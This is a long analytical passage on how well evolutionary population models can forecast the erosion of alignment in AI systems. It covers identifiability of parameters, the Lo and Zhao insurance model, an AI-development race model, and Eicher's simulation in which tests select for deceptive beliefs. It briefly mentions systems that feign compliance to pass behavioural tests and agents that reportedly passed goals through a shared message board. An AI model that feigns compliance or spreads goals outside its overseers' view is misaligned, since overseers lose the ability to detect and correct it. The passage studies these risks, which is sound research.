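An equation for the surroundings adds parameters to the model, such as how fast public trust recovers or how strongly buyers react to a scandal. Modelers have to estimate these parameters before they can forecast anything. The available data are sometimes too few or too noisy to determine them, and sometimes of a kind that could not determine them even if they were plentiful and precise.

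A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data on the modelled quantities would determine it uniquely. Formally, let y(p) be the observations a model predicts with parameter values p. *On structural and practical identifiability* (2021) defines parameter pᵢ as identifiable if, for all p and p′, y(p) = y(p′) implies pᵢ = pᵢ′. Otherwise, one can change the parameter, adjust others to compensate, and get exactly the same observations.

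Practical identifiability concerns whether the available data can narrow a parameter down. It has no universally accepted definition, as *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) points out. One definition, cited in *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (2024), requires the estimate to have a finite confidence interval.

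More informative data can fix a practical failure, but according to *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018), a structural failure remains unless the modeller measures something new or changes the model. A model with a structural failure can still fit the data well. Villaverde and Banga (2017), in *Dynamical compensation and structural identifiability*, call the estimated values of structurally unidentifiable parameters meaningless and add that the model's predictions about anything unmeasured can be wrong.

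### Payoffs that leave no trace in the shares

When fitness depends on the mix of types, modellers often use a payoff matrix M, in which Mᵢₖ is what type i gets from meeting type k. If types meet at random, the fitness of type i is Σₖ xₖMᵢₖ, where xₖ is the share of type k in the population.

Adding a constant b to every entry in column m gives every type b more whenever it meets type m, so every type's fitness rises by b·xₘ. Mean fitness rises by the same amount, so the difference between each type's fitness and the mean, which drives the continuous replicator equation, does not change. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) proves this for any number of types. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) calls such a change a "gauge transformation", after the physics term for changes that do not affect anything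 observable.

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section and add 4 to both payoffs for meeting a defector:

| | Meets a cooperator | Meets a defector, original game | Meets a defector, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator gets | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Defector gets | 5 | 1 | 5 |

If a share x of the population cooperates, defectors get a payoff 1 + x higher than cooperators do in both games, so they take over along the same curve. When almost everyone cooperates at the start, the average payoff falls from about 3 to 1 in the original game but rises from about 3 to 5 in the altered one. No one could tell from a perfect record of the shares whether the takeover left the players worse or better off.

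With two types, the matrix has four payoffs, but the shares determine only the difference between the two payoffs in each column (here 2 and 1). The same is true of the discrete equation if the payoffs are log fitnesses.

In a model of AI systems, a column constant could represent unconstrained systems that make people less willing to use AI products of any kind. This effect would appear in the total number of systems in use but not in the shares. *Persistence-infectivity trade-offs in environmentally transmitted pathogens change population-level disease dynamics* (2018) makes the general point that parameters that can't be told apart using one measured output may be distinguishable using another.

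### Selection per year and selection per generation

Market data come with dates, but the selection coefficient s is per generation. If a generation lasts T years, t years contain t/T generations, and in a two-type model with constant fitness

log odds after t years = log odds at the start + (s/T)·t.

The data determine the slope s/T. Doubling both s and T leaves it unchanged, so shares recorded over calendar time cannot determine s and T separately. *Survival in the replicator model* states the same symmetry for the continuous equation, where multiplying every fitness by the same constant changes only the time scale.

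Suppose the constrained type falls from 90 to 50 percent in ten years. The slope of its log-odds is then −ln 9 / 10, or −0.22 per year. If generations last three months, s is −0.055, and giving the constrained type 6 percent more copies each generation would stop the decline. If they last a year, s is −0.22, and it would take 25 percent more copies.

A forecaster who only wants to extend the curve can ignore this, because both versions give the same dates. Their forecasts differ when the pace of development changes. Halving the time between releases doubles the yearly decline if the disadvantage arises anew with every release, but makes little difference if it arises when customers review their suppliers once a year.

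### A balance that reveals only a ratio

A stable share is even less informative. Let the constrained type have fitness 1 − c and the unconstrained type fitness 1, and suppose developers retrain a fraction μ of the unconstrained type's offspring into constrained systems. If x is the constrained share, its next value is

[x(1 − c) + μ(1 − x)] / (1 − c·x).

Setting this equal to x and simplifying gives c·x(1 − x) = μ(1 − x), so the population balances at x = μ/c, provided μ is smaller than c. In the running example, retraining 4.5 percent of offspring therefore held the population at 90 percent against a cost of 5 percent. A cost of 1 percent with 0.9 percent retraining gives the same balance, as does a cost of 50 percent with 45 percent retraining.

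These populations look identical until something disturbs them. If developers stopped retraining, the constrained share would fall from 90 percent to half in about 219 generations with a 1 percent fitness disadvantage, 43 with a 5 percent disadvantage, and 3 with a 50 percent disadvantage. Someone who saw a steady 90 percent and concluded that serving human values puts systems at little disadvantage could be badly wrong.

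Baby-name data have a similar limit. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (O'Dwyer and Kandler, 2017) models parents who copy names at random, and derives how many names should have one bearer, two bearers and so on over a long period. The result depends only on the ratio of the rate at which a name loses bearers to the rate at which it gains them. The best estimate of this ratio is K/(K − S), where K is the number of babies and S is the number of different names. For 10,000 babies with 500 names, the estimate is about 1.05 whether names turn over quickly or slowly.

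The formula μ/c also assumes that the population has reached equilibrium. *Revealing patterns of cultural transmission from frequency data* (Crema, Kandler and Shennan, 2016) examines decorated Neolithic pottery from western Germany and argues that the usual assumption of equilibrium is unwarranted there and could lead to wrong conclusions. In the running example, an observer could easily mistake the slow start of the decline for equilibrium and infer a good deal of retraining when there is none.

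### Early data that fit two different futures

Parameters can be structurally identifiable and still be out of reach in practice. Suppose the unconstrained type starts at 1 percent of the population and has a constant advantage of 0.05 in log fitness per generation. Alternatively, suppose buyers grow warier as it spreads, so that its advantage is 0.05 − 0.10u, where u is its share. In continuous time, the unconstrained share develops as follows:

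| Generation | Constant advantage | Advantage that shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 33 | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| 50 | 11% | 9% |
| 100 | 60% | 31% |
| Long run | 100% | 50% |

The unconstrained type stops spreading when its share, u, reaches one half if its advantage shrinks to zero at that point, but it takes over completely if the advantage is constant. After 33 generations, or 8 to 33 years on Lo and Zhao's figures, the shares predicted under the two assumptions differ by less than half a percentage point.

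Distinguishing an unconstrained share of 5.0 percent from one of 4.6 percent with reasonable confidence would take a random sample of about 14,000 systems, all classified correctly. If evaluators mislabelled 1 percent of constrained systems as unconstrained, the measured share would rise by nearly one percentage point, more than twice the difference between the two figures.

In practice the problem is harder, because nobody would know beforehand that the initial advantage was 0.05. With a constant advantage of 0.0476, the unconstrained type's share also reaches 4.6 percent at generation 33, and until then it stays within about 0.04 percentage points of its share under the shrinking advantage. Perfect data would still distinguish the constant advantage from the shrinking one, since the growth rates at any two different shares determine both numbers in the rule 0.05 − 0.10u. Real data almost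 certainly would not until the unconstrained type was much more common.

Lo and Zhao found a similar delay when they simulated what happens after human control over AI reproduction ends. In three cases with different parameters, the average aligned share was still at least 87 percent after 50 AI generations, although selection was moving it toward 48, 38 and 20 percent. Depending on the case, it typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to these values.

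The insurance argument depends on the parameter p, the chance per generation of a shock that hits a whole lineage at once, but there are no data on p. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they have no series of events matching their definition of a shock, which requires a shared failure that eliminates every AI instance that nobody restores.

A short series without any such failure would do little to narrow the estimate of p. If p were 14 percent, a lineage would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 20 generations without a failure, so that outcome would be roughly compatible with any value from 0 to 14 percent. In the simplest version of the model, selection favours an aligned share of p/c, so with c at 0.10 the data would allow anything from no alignment to full alignment. Pooling many lineages would give more information, but less than their number suggests if they depend on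 the same data centres and suppliers.

### Three explanations for the same decline

Even an accurate record of a decline leaves its cause open. Suppose the share of systems with aligned behaviour falls from 90.0 to 89.5 percent in one generation. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Selection against constraints.** People make 0.95 copies of a constrained system for every copy of an unconstrained one, as in the running example.
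- **Retraining.** People copy both kinds equally, but about 0.5 percent of the constrained systems' offspring lose their constraints in training.
- **A correlated capability.** Constraints have no effect on copying, but people make 1.1 copies of a highly capable system for every copy of a less capable one. All the unconstrained systems are highly capable, and only 45 percent of the constrained ones are.

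If nothing else changes, the aligned share then develops like this:

| Explanation | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 50 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection against constraints | 89.5% | 84% | 41% | 5% |
| Retraining | 89.5% | 85% | 69% | 53% |
| Correlated capability | 89.5% | 86% | 80% | 80% |

If the third explanation is right, the decline stops by itself, as in the earlier example where half the aligned systems were as fit as their rivals.

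In the Price equation, retraining appears in the transmission term, while the other two explanations both produce a negative selection term. The selection term measures the covariance between alignment and fitness, which does not show that alignment caused the difference in fitness.

Each explanation calls for a different response. If constraints themselves reduce copying, a developer who keeps them will keep falling behind unless customers or governments reward them. If retraining removes the constraints, the developer can address the cause by changing its own training process, which subsidizing customers to choose constrained systems would not do. If differences in capability are responsible, helping the weaker constrained systems become more capable would work better than a permanent subsidy, which would compensate developers for a disadvantage that constraints do not cause.

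The cause also determines whether a decline counts as value erosion. Competition may lead developers to loosen constraints in training after a rival has done so, or they may loosen them by accident while improving something else.

The third explanation has a counterpart in biology, where a harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one on the same chromosome. Yeh, Fogarty and Kandler (2019) simulated the cultural version in *Cultural linkage*. Individuals carried several traits, some of them linked, and copied linked traits together. They could see how successful another individual was overall, but not which trait was responsible. When links were common, traits could spread because they were linked to a useful one. People choosing an AI model are in much the same position, since they usually have to adopt all of its traits or none.

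### What cultural evolution researchers could infer

Anthropologists and archaeologists have worked on this kind of inference for decades, because they often know how common a custom or a style of pot was but not how people learned it. In *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017) tested how much researchers could infer from such data under ideal conditions. They simulated small populations in which people learned from their parents, from peers, from older people or from anybody, and no variant of a trait was better than another. They ran the model 30,000 times for each way of learning, and called two ways distinguishable if the resulting population patterns overlapped by less than 20 percent.

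When variants changed slowly, no statistic could distinguish the ways of learning. In a population of 50 with rapid change, the results for two ways of learning still overlapped by 39 to 69 percent, depending on the pair, even with a complete list of how common each variant was at one moment. A record over time worked better. The average time a variant remained the most common distinguished four of the six pairs, but this assumed that the researcher knew which variant was most common at every step.

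Kandler and colleagues also found that, for traits measured on a continuous scale, the population average showed no detectable trace of how people had learned them. The Price equation tracks this average. Sorting such a trait into two or three categories was generally not enough to distinguish the ways of learning over time, but five or ten categories worked about as well as a trait with separate variants. Most discussions of AI use only two categories, aligned and not aligned. Kandler and colleagues did not test whether selection can be distinguished from retraining, so their percentages do not apply to that problem, but there is little reason to expect a two-way label to make it easier.

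Data on popular variants alone can mislead. When O'Dwyer and Kandler applied their model to Australian baby names, random copying fitted the common names well but not the rare ones. A version with a bias against new names reproduced the whole distribution. Surveys of AI use tend to cover the few best-known AI models, so they could miss similar evidence from the less common ones.

Population structure can also look like selection. Kandler, Fogarty and Karsdorp (2023), in *The interplay between age structure and cultural transmission*, simulated newcomers who copied at random, but only from individuals who had just learned. Standard tests can reject random copying in such a population, even though nobody prefers any variant. AI developers who build mainly on the newest models would create a similar restriction. Kandler and colleagues trained a classifier on simulated data and could sometimes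 recover both the age structure and the type of copying, but they found hard limits on what data from a single point in time can reveal.

Kandler and colleagues recommend using population data to rule out processes that probably did not produce them, instead of trying to identify the one that did. This is sensible as long as nobody treats the last remaining process as proven. *The method of exclusion (still) cannot identify specific mechanisms of cultural inheritance* describes a model of wild apes in which simpler kinds of social learning produced the patterns that other researchers had taken as evidence of copying. Copying is therefore not needed to explain the patterns, though the result does not rule it out.

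### Observations that would separate the explanations

Records of individual systems would help more than a longer series of shares. With a register of which system each new one came from, plus the same behavioural tests on parents and offspring, an analyst could calculate both terms of the Price equation. Comparing systems of equal capability would then separate the two explanations that involve selection:

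| Observation | Selection against constraints | Retraining | Correlated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of a constrained system's offspring | Stays constrained | Sometimes loses its constraints | Stays constrained |
| Copies made of equally capable systems | Fewer if constrained | Equal | Equal |

If the constraints themselves make a system less capable, comparing systems at equal capability hides part of the disadvantage they cause. To avoid this, a developer could make two versions of one base model, one with the constraints and one without, assign customers to them at random, and record how many keep using the version they were given. The difference in retention would then include the effect of any capability lost to the constraints and exclude unrelated differences between models.

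Such a trial measures the disadvantage at the current mix of types. Researchers would have to repeat it with unconstrained systems already common to find out whether the unconstrained type would stop at half the market or take all of it. When unconstrained systems hold 40 percent of the market, the constant advantage is still 0.05, but the shrinking one is only 0.01. If customers chose between the two versions in proportion to fitness, 51.2 percent would choose the unconstrained one in the first case and 50.2 percent in the second. Researchers would need about 10,000 independent choices for the difference between these percentages to equal two standard errors. The artificial market would also have to reproduce real buyers' wariness, which may take years to develop.

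Resolving the structural failures requires new kinds of measurement. Counting the total number of systems in use, as well as each type's share, would reveal effects on all types at once. Release and replacement dates would give the length of a generation. Developers could separate the effects of retraining from those of selection in a stable population by suspending retraining for one generation. The share of constrained systems would then fall from 90 percent to 89.9 percent if constraints reduced fitness by 1 percent, to 89.5 percent if they reduced it by 5 percent, and to 82 percent if they reduced it by 50 percent.

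To estimate the shock probability, developers would have to keep a shared log of failures that hit many instances of a lineage at once, recording how many instances recovered and who restored them. They would have to log near misses separately, because an outage from which every instance recovers without help is not a shock in Lo and Zhao's sense.

All of this assumes that the behavioural tests work. A system that feigns compliance would appear in the register as constrained, and so would its offspring. If such systems were spreading, the records would still show a stable aligned share and no loss of constraints in retraining.

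## How far the results move when assumptions change

Because the available data leave many parameters uncertain, modellers often try a range of values and see how much the forecast changes. In the running example, lowering the constrained type's disadvantage from 5 to 4 percent delays the halfway point from generation 43 to generation 54. This tests only the numbers in the equations. Adding a third type at generation 50 changed the equations, and it turned lasting erosion into a temporary dip even though both original fitnesses stayed the same. A forecast can be sensitive to parameter values, to the model's form, or to both, and a modeller learns little about one by testing the other.

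### Random draws for the insurance model

Lo and Zhao tried out parameter values on a large scale for their insurance model. They checked how often selection favours enough alignment for the human population to survive, however common AI becomes. In the baseline, they drew values at random and independently from these ranges:

- a shock probability of 0.1 to 5 percent per AI generation
- an alignment cost of 2 to 50 percent
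- institutions that direct their help to systems they judge to be aligned 50 to 100 percent of the time, and misjudge up to 30 percent of systems
- a required aligned share of 10 to 90 percent

When humans gave no rewards in normal generations and lineages could not restore themselves, selection favoured enough alignment in only 2.4 percent of 400,000 draws.

A draw from the middle of the ranges, with a shock probability p of about 0.7 percent and a cost c of 10 percent, shows why. Human restoration alone can never support an aligned share above p/c, which is 7 percent here, below even the lowest required share. With middle values for the institutions, targeting accuracy is 0.675, and so much help reaches self-directed systems that selection favours no alignment at all.

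Lo and Zhao then moved the ranges to more favourable values, with another 400,000 draws for each scenario. The last two columns show how often selection favoured enough alignment:

| Parameter | More favourable range | Only this range changed | All ranges except this one changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock probability | 1–10% | 11.9% | 71.9% |
| Alignment cost | 0.5–5% | 20.1% | 66.4% |
| Targeting | 90–100% directed help, up to 5% misjudged | 10.4% | 62.9% |
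| Required share | 2–20% | 5.5% | 88.9% |

With all four ranges changed, the figure was 99.7 percent.

How much a parameter matters depends on the values of the others. Better targeting helps less than lower costs when everything else stays at the baseline, but poor targeting is the biggest obstacle when everything else is favourable. Varying one parameter at a time would probably understate the importance of targeting.

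The ranking also depends on how far Lo and Zhao moved each range. The middle value of the cost falls by a factor of 6.3, while the middle value of the shock probability rises by a factor of 4.5. Since p/c is the ratio of shock probability to cost, part of the apparent advantage of lower costs comes from the larger change in cost.

The baseline also assumes that humans give systems no rewards in normal generations and that lineages cannot restore themselves. If humans instead reward systems in normal generations with 20 percent of a normal generation's yield, the baseline figure rises from 2.4 to 36.4 percent, because rewards that are targeted well enough can support full alignment even when shocks are rare. If lineages can restore themselves at a tenth of human capacity, selection favours no alignment in 95 percent of draws.

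None of these percentages is the probability of a real outcome. With 400,000 draws, random error in the 2.4 percent is only about 0.05 percentage points, but that precision applies only to the simulation. Lo and Zhao chose the parameter ranges for illustration and did not estimate them from data. They also drew the parameters independently, which assumes, for example, that alignment is no easier to recognise when it is more costly. Even in a draw that passes the test, humans and AI may not both survive, because survival also depends on how fast each population grows.

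Changing only the distributions within the ranges also changes the result. Lo and Zhao's baseline uses log-uniform distributions for p and c, under which a value is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 percent as between 2 and 4. With uniform distributions, the result falls from 2.4 percent to 1.5 percent. The share of draws with a shock probability above 2.5 percent rises from 18 to 51 percent, which favours alignment, but the share with costs below 5 percent falls from 28 to 6 percent. Using a log-uniform distribution for the required share instead raises the baseline result from 2.4 to 3.2 percent. The evidence does not favour any of these distributions over the others.

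### From generations to years

Forecasts of how long erosion takes vary at least as much. Lo and Zhao's simulated populations typically needed 600 to 2,200 AI generations to adjust after human control ended. That is 150 to 550 years if a generation lasts three months, and 600 to 2,200 years if it lasts a year.

The same model can produce much faster erosion. With no shocks, no rewards and a 5 percent disadvantage, it becomes the running example, which reaches its halfway point in 11 to 43 years for the same generation lengths.

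Selection is slow in Lo and Zhao's simulations because lineages close to the best mixture grow at almost the same rate. In the earlier example where an aligned share of 50 percent was best, a lineage with that share has log growth per generation only about 0.00028 higher than a lineage at 45 percent. If the two start out equally common, the better one takes about 16,400 generations on average to become 100 times as common as the other. Against a fully aligned lineage, the advantage is 0.017, and the same change takes about 280 generations.

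One of the three simulated populations was heading for an aligned share of 20 percent, but humans needed at least a third to survive. The model therefore forecasts a disaster for humans, though it might be centuries away. It also assumes that costs, shocks and targeting stay the same until then, which is hard to believe even over one century.

### A race whose length decides the advice

An assumed timeline can also reverse a model's policy advice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between teams competing for supremacy in some area of AI. Safe teams pay for precautions in every round and need W rounds to finish. Unsafe teams skip the precautions and work faster, but they risk a disaster that wipes out all their gains, and they may lose a round's income if caught. Conditionally safe teams start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous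 round. Teams tend to imitate others that earn more.

In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything earned along the way. Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast. Two unsafe teams finish sooner than two safe ones, which multiplies each team's expected prize per round by 1.5 and by the chance of avoiding a disaster. Both teams are therefore better off if both are safe when the probability of disaster is above 33 percent. But an unsafe team racing against a safe one takes the whole prize, so imitation favours unsafe teams until this probability reaches 78 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should restrain unsafe development when the probability is between 33 and 78 percent.

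In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and the advice can reverse. The following example uses their payoffs: a prize of 10,000, a market worth 4 per round, and precautions that cost 1 per round. The chance of disaster is 40 percent, and the chance of being found out is 30 percent per round.

| | 100 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff per round if both teams are safe | 51.0 | 1.01 |
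| Average payoff per round if both are unsafe | 46.1 | 1.10 |
| Behaviour that imitation favours | Unsafe | Safe |
| Advice | Restrain risk-taking | Encourage risk-taking |

Only the number of rounds differs between the two columns. In the long race, two unsafe teams do slightly better than two safe ones because precautions lower a team's payoff. Imitation still favours safety, because an unsafe team no longer gains enough from beating a safe rival to make up for the risk of disaster. In between, from about 5,400 to 13,000 rounds, unsafe development is both better for the teams and favoured by imitation, so the model implies that they should be left alone.

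The results depend mainly on the size of the prize divided by the number of rounds, so "short" and "long" here refer to more than time. A race of a million rounds for a prize of 100 million leads to the same advice as a race of 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000. The advice for long races therefore may not apply if AI supremacy is distant but enormously valuable.

The advice to encourage risk-taking also depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues test a version in which a disaster also harms the other teams in the race, but that version does not include the public. In the long race above, unsafe development gains each team only about 0.09 per round. If it causes more expected harm than that to everyone else, the advice no longer holds.

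The number of competitors also affects the advice. With five teams instead of two, the range in which a short race needs regulation grows from 33–78 percent to 33–94 percent, because one unsafe team is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) finds that the need for regulation falls when the same race is run on networks where some developers have many more connections than others. The network changes which teams interact, so it alters the form of the model even if the payoffs, speeds and risks stay the same.

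### Instances that act together

Lo and Zhao's insurance argument also depends on the form of the model, because it requires the instances of a lineage to act independently. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao instead make all instances of a lineage act alike in each generation. The lineage still takes the aligned action with probability a, but it can no longer spread its risk across instances.

Without rewards, its long-run growth rate becomes

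a·[p·log(q·h_H + h_A) + (1 − p)·log(m(1 − c))] + (1 − a)·[p·log((1 − q)·h_H + h_A) + (1 − p)·log m].

The first bracket is the growth rate of a fully aligned lineage, and the second is that of a fully self-directed one. Any mixture grows at a weighted average of the two, so the best choice is always one extreme or the other, except when they are exactly equal. With p = 0.05, c = 0.10 and no self-restoration, selection favours these aligned shares:

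| Targeting accuracy | Instances act independently | Instances act together |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 38% | 100% |
| 0.87 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 18% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0% |

When instances act together, the lineage switches from keeping its alignment to losing it at a targeting accuracy of about 0.88. A drop in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.87 therefore eliminates alignment in a coordinated lineage, but lowers it by only five percentage points in a lineage of independent instances. Coordination also lowers the self-restoration capacity at which alignment is lost. Under perfect targeting, that threshold is about 16 percent of human capacity for a coordinated lineage, compared with 53 percent for independent instances.

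Lo and Zhao conclude that coordination makes alignment harder to sustain. Coordination does narrow the conditions under which any alignment survives, but when targeting is accurate enough, a coordinated lineage ends up more aligned than an independent one. It is unclear whether the coordinated or the independent model fits AI better. Separately deployed copies of a model may behave differently because they receive different tasks, but they share the same weights and may respond the same way to the same situation. Varying p, c and q within the independent model would never have revealed the sudden switch.

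### Beliefs selected by a test

Changing a population model's form can also change which parameters matter. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of AI models that reproduce according to their results on alignment tests. Each AI model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on the test score and another for its true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value, whether or not any system intends to deceive.

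Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's result on that question is an average of their scores. A model's fitness is its average result over the questions. Its expected number of descendants is proportional to e^(β × fitness), where β is the strength of selection. If one model's fitness is 0.1 higher than another's, it has on average about 1.1 times as many descendants at β = 1 and 4.5 times as many at β = 15. True value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the score.

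Eicher added complications over five levels and ran 50 simulations for each setting:

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | One bell-shaped distribution of beliefs, varying the score–value correlation and selection strength separately |
| 1 | The same, varying both together |
| 2 | Three clusters of beliefs |
| 3 | Mutation, and questions that activate similar beliefs together |
| 4 | Tests that change over time and evaluators that improve |

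At level 0, the outcome depended largely on the correlation between score and true value. With no correlation, 35 percent of beliefs were deceptive at the end and the average true value was −0.03. With perfect correlation, no beliefs were deceptive and the average true value was 0.40. Test scores were nearly the same in both cases, so an observer who saw only the scores could not have told which population contained deceptive beliefs.

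For a correlation of ρ, the starting share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π), which gives 25 percent at ρ = 0 and still 10 percent at ρ = 0.8. With no correlation, half of the beliefs that raise the score have negative value, so selecting for high scores pushes the deceptive share from 25 percent towards 50.

Selection strength (β) hardly affected the final population at this level. The final deceptive share stayed between 19 and 21 percent across all values of β, although the population reached it sooner under stronger selection. Without mutation, selection can only act on the models that existed at the start. When Eicher varied selection strength and the correlation together at level 1, stronger selection slightly lowered true value if the correlation was below 0.6, but any effect on the deceptive share was too weak to establish.

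Level 2 replaced the single distribution with three clusters. Benign beliefs had an average value of 0.7 and an average score of 0.7. Neutral beliefs had an average value of 0.1 and an average score of 0.2, while deceptive beliefs had an average value of −0.7 and an average score of 0.7. When 10 percent of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster at the start, about 32 percent were deceptive at the end, compared with 55 percent when half came from that cluster.

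The rise from 10 to 32 percent overstates the change, because the two figures count different things. The 10 percent counts only beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 32 percent includes every belief with a positive score and a negative value. Some neutral beliefs also fit that description, since their average value is close to zero. If neutral beliefs made up 45 percent of the pool and a quarter of them fit, the second measure would start at about 21 percent.

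The average true value also changed sign with the form of the distribution. When Eicher varied selection strength, the average ended between 0.17 and 0.23 with one distribution and between −0.05 and −0.08 with three clusters. Nobody has measured whether either distribution is close to the properties of real AI systems, or which is closer.

Mutation made selection strength matter much more for test scores. At β = 15, the average score was 0.70 without mutation and 0.96 with it, because offspring kept acquiring new beliefs for selection to act on. The average true value did not improve and was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection. This makes sense because benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average score, so the test cannot distinguish the two clusters. Activating similar beliefs together had little effect alone but raised the score to 0.99 when combined with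 mutation.

At level 4, Eicher compared several changes with a baseline. Tests that targeted common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.06 when used alone. Evaluators whose scores tracked true value better over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but average test scores also fell. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.12, with no detectable change in test scores. Eicher concludes that the combination improved all three measures, but the results support this for only two.

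Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether the combined effect depends on all three. The simulation also has no direct penalty for causing harm. If customers abandoned systems after a disaster, beliefs with very negative value would reduce fitness, and the deceptive share might fall even without better tests. Eicher lists such a penalty among future extensions.

### Functions that look the same

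Wood and Thomas (1999), in *Super-sensitivity to structure in biological models*, found that a change of form too small to notice on a graph can have as large an effect as the changes described so far, which are easy to see in the equations. They wanted to predict whether a fungus could control grasshoppers, which damage crops in West Africa. In a field experiment in Benin, they put out infected grasshopper carcasses at several densities, placed cages of healthy insects over them for three days, and counted how many became infected.

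Their population model needed a function for how the risk of infection rises with the amount of fungus, A. They had no detailed theory of infection, so they fitted three functions from earlier research. With the best-fitting parameters, the daily risk of infection at three densities is:

| Function | A = 0.01 | A = 0.1 | A = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40·A^0.68 | 0.017 | 0.084 | 0.176 |
| 0.16·ln(1 + 6.9·A) | 0.011 | 0.084 | 0.179 |
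| 0.43·A/(0.41 + A) | 0.010 | 0.084 | 0.182 |

All three functions explained 72 or 73 percent of the variation in the data, and no statistical test could separate them. With the first function, the model predicted that spraying the fungus once would control the grasshoppers permanently, but with the other two it predicted that farmers would have to spray again about every six years.

Wood and Thomas were unusually careful about uncertainty in the parameters. For each function, they generated 99 alternative sets of parameters consistent with the experiment and ran the model with all of them. The resulting curves for a single function differed more from one another than the three best fits did, but the function's qualitative prediction never changed, so an ordinary sensitivity analysis would have made each prediction look secure.

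They explain this by treating each curve as a point in a space of possible curves. Changing a function's parameters moves the curve along a restricted path, and the prediction may stay the same along that path even though a small step in another direction can change it. To test this, they blended the first two functions in varying proportions and compared the effects with those of changing the first function's parameters. When the changes were the same size, measured by the area between the curves, blending changed the predicted peak number of grasshoppers far more.

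The curves in the table differ most when there is little fungus. This is probably why the predictions diverge, since only 2 percent of the fungus survives from one rainy season to the next, so it has to spread again from a low density.

In *Topological sensitivity analysis for systems biology*, Babtie, Kirk and Stumpf similarly warn that considering only parameter uncertainty in models of biological systems can lead to wrong inferences. Neither work shows that every model is this fragile, and a modeller can find out whether a particular model is only by trying other functions.

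A forecast of value erosion is similarly weak when constrained systems become rare. Whether they disappear or survive in a small part of the market depends on how buyers treat them when their share is 1 or 2 percent. A modeller who fits a function to data from a market where constrained systems hold 50 to 90 percent has to extrapolate to these low shares, and functions that fit the data equally well can give different results there for which type of system has the advantage.

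## Which qualitative conclusions survive

Functions that fit the data equally well can give different forecasts but still agree on less specific conclusions, such as which type becomes more common in the long run. Robustness analysis is the search for conclusions that hold across models with different assumptions. The ecologist Richard Levins argued for it in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every manageable model of a population leaves something out, so he recommended studying a problem with several models that leave out different things. If they all lead to the same result, it probably does not depend on any one omission.

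In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), the philosopher Michael Weisberg describes a procedure in which the modeller finds a result that several models share, identifies the common structure that produces it, works out what that structure corresponds to in the world, and then looks for conditions under which the result no longer holds. The modeller can then conclude that if the structure is present and nothing interferes, the result follows. Finding out whether a real population has that structure requires observation.

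The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models guarantees a result only if we know that one of the models is true. If all of them are false, they may agree because they share a mistake. Varying some assumptions doesn't test the ones that stay fixed. For example, replicator models with two, three or twenty types all predict that no new type will appear, because they all assume a fixed list of types. Wybo Houkes and Krist Vaesen, discussing models of cultural evolution in *Robust! Handle with Care* (2012), warned that robustness analysis may have little or no value for judging a model.

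It is easier to test a claim that something must happen. One coherent model in which it does not happen shows that the general premises do not guarantee it, although this leaves open how often it happens in reality. By these standards, three conclusions about value erosion hold up and four do not:

| Claim | Holds? | Conditions or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A persistent, uncompensated cost drives a heritable trait down | Yes | Offspring keep the trait, few other systems acquire it, and people copy successful types more |
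| Alignment established under human control lasts only if later selection favours it | Yes | No one keeps restoring alignment by retraining |
| Selection favours deception that adds to fitness, along with capability | Yes | Successors can inherit deception, and it does not cost too much capability |
| Erosion is inevitable | No | Human help after shared failures can favour costly alignment |
| Erosion is steady | No | Shocks can reverse the trend for many generations |
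| Erosion ends in total loss | No | Selection can favour a partly aligned population |
| Erosion can be dated | No | Chance alone can move the date by more than a hundred generations |

### A cost that nothing offsets

In the running example, the constrained type's log odds fall by the same amount every generation. Its share falls towards zero only because these losses add up without limit. If the selection coefficient started at −0.05 and shrank by a tenth each generation, the total loss in log odds could never exceed 0.05/(1 − 0.9), or 0.5, and the constrained share would settle at about 84.5 percent.

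Chassang's farming game leads to the same conclusion. An altruistic farm that gives half its beer to humans makes the same trades as a selfish one but has half as much left for expansion, so altruists die out. Refusing to trade with selfish farms helps only if someone enforces the refusal. Suppose every farm shares and rejects partners that do not share, but no farm checks whether its partners reject anyone. A farm that drops its refusal rule then loses nothing and may gain trades. As more farms drop the rule, selfish farms find partners again. Adding a rule against farms that fail to refuse selfish partners creates the same problem, because nobody enforces the new rule. Norm enforcers avoid this by also rejecting partners that weaken their refusal rules.

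The conclusion fails if enough systems acquire the trait from outside. When 1 percent of each type's offspring switched to the other type, the constrained share stopped falling at 16 percent. Behaviour can also spread without being inherited. Chassang notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident apparently did not make full copies of themselves, but passed discoveries and goals to one another through a shared message board. A habit that spreads this way can become common even if the systems that started it leave few descendants.

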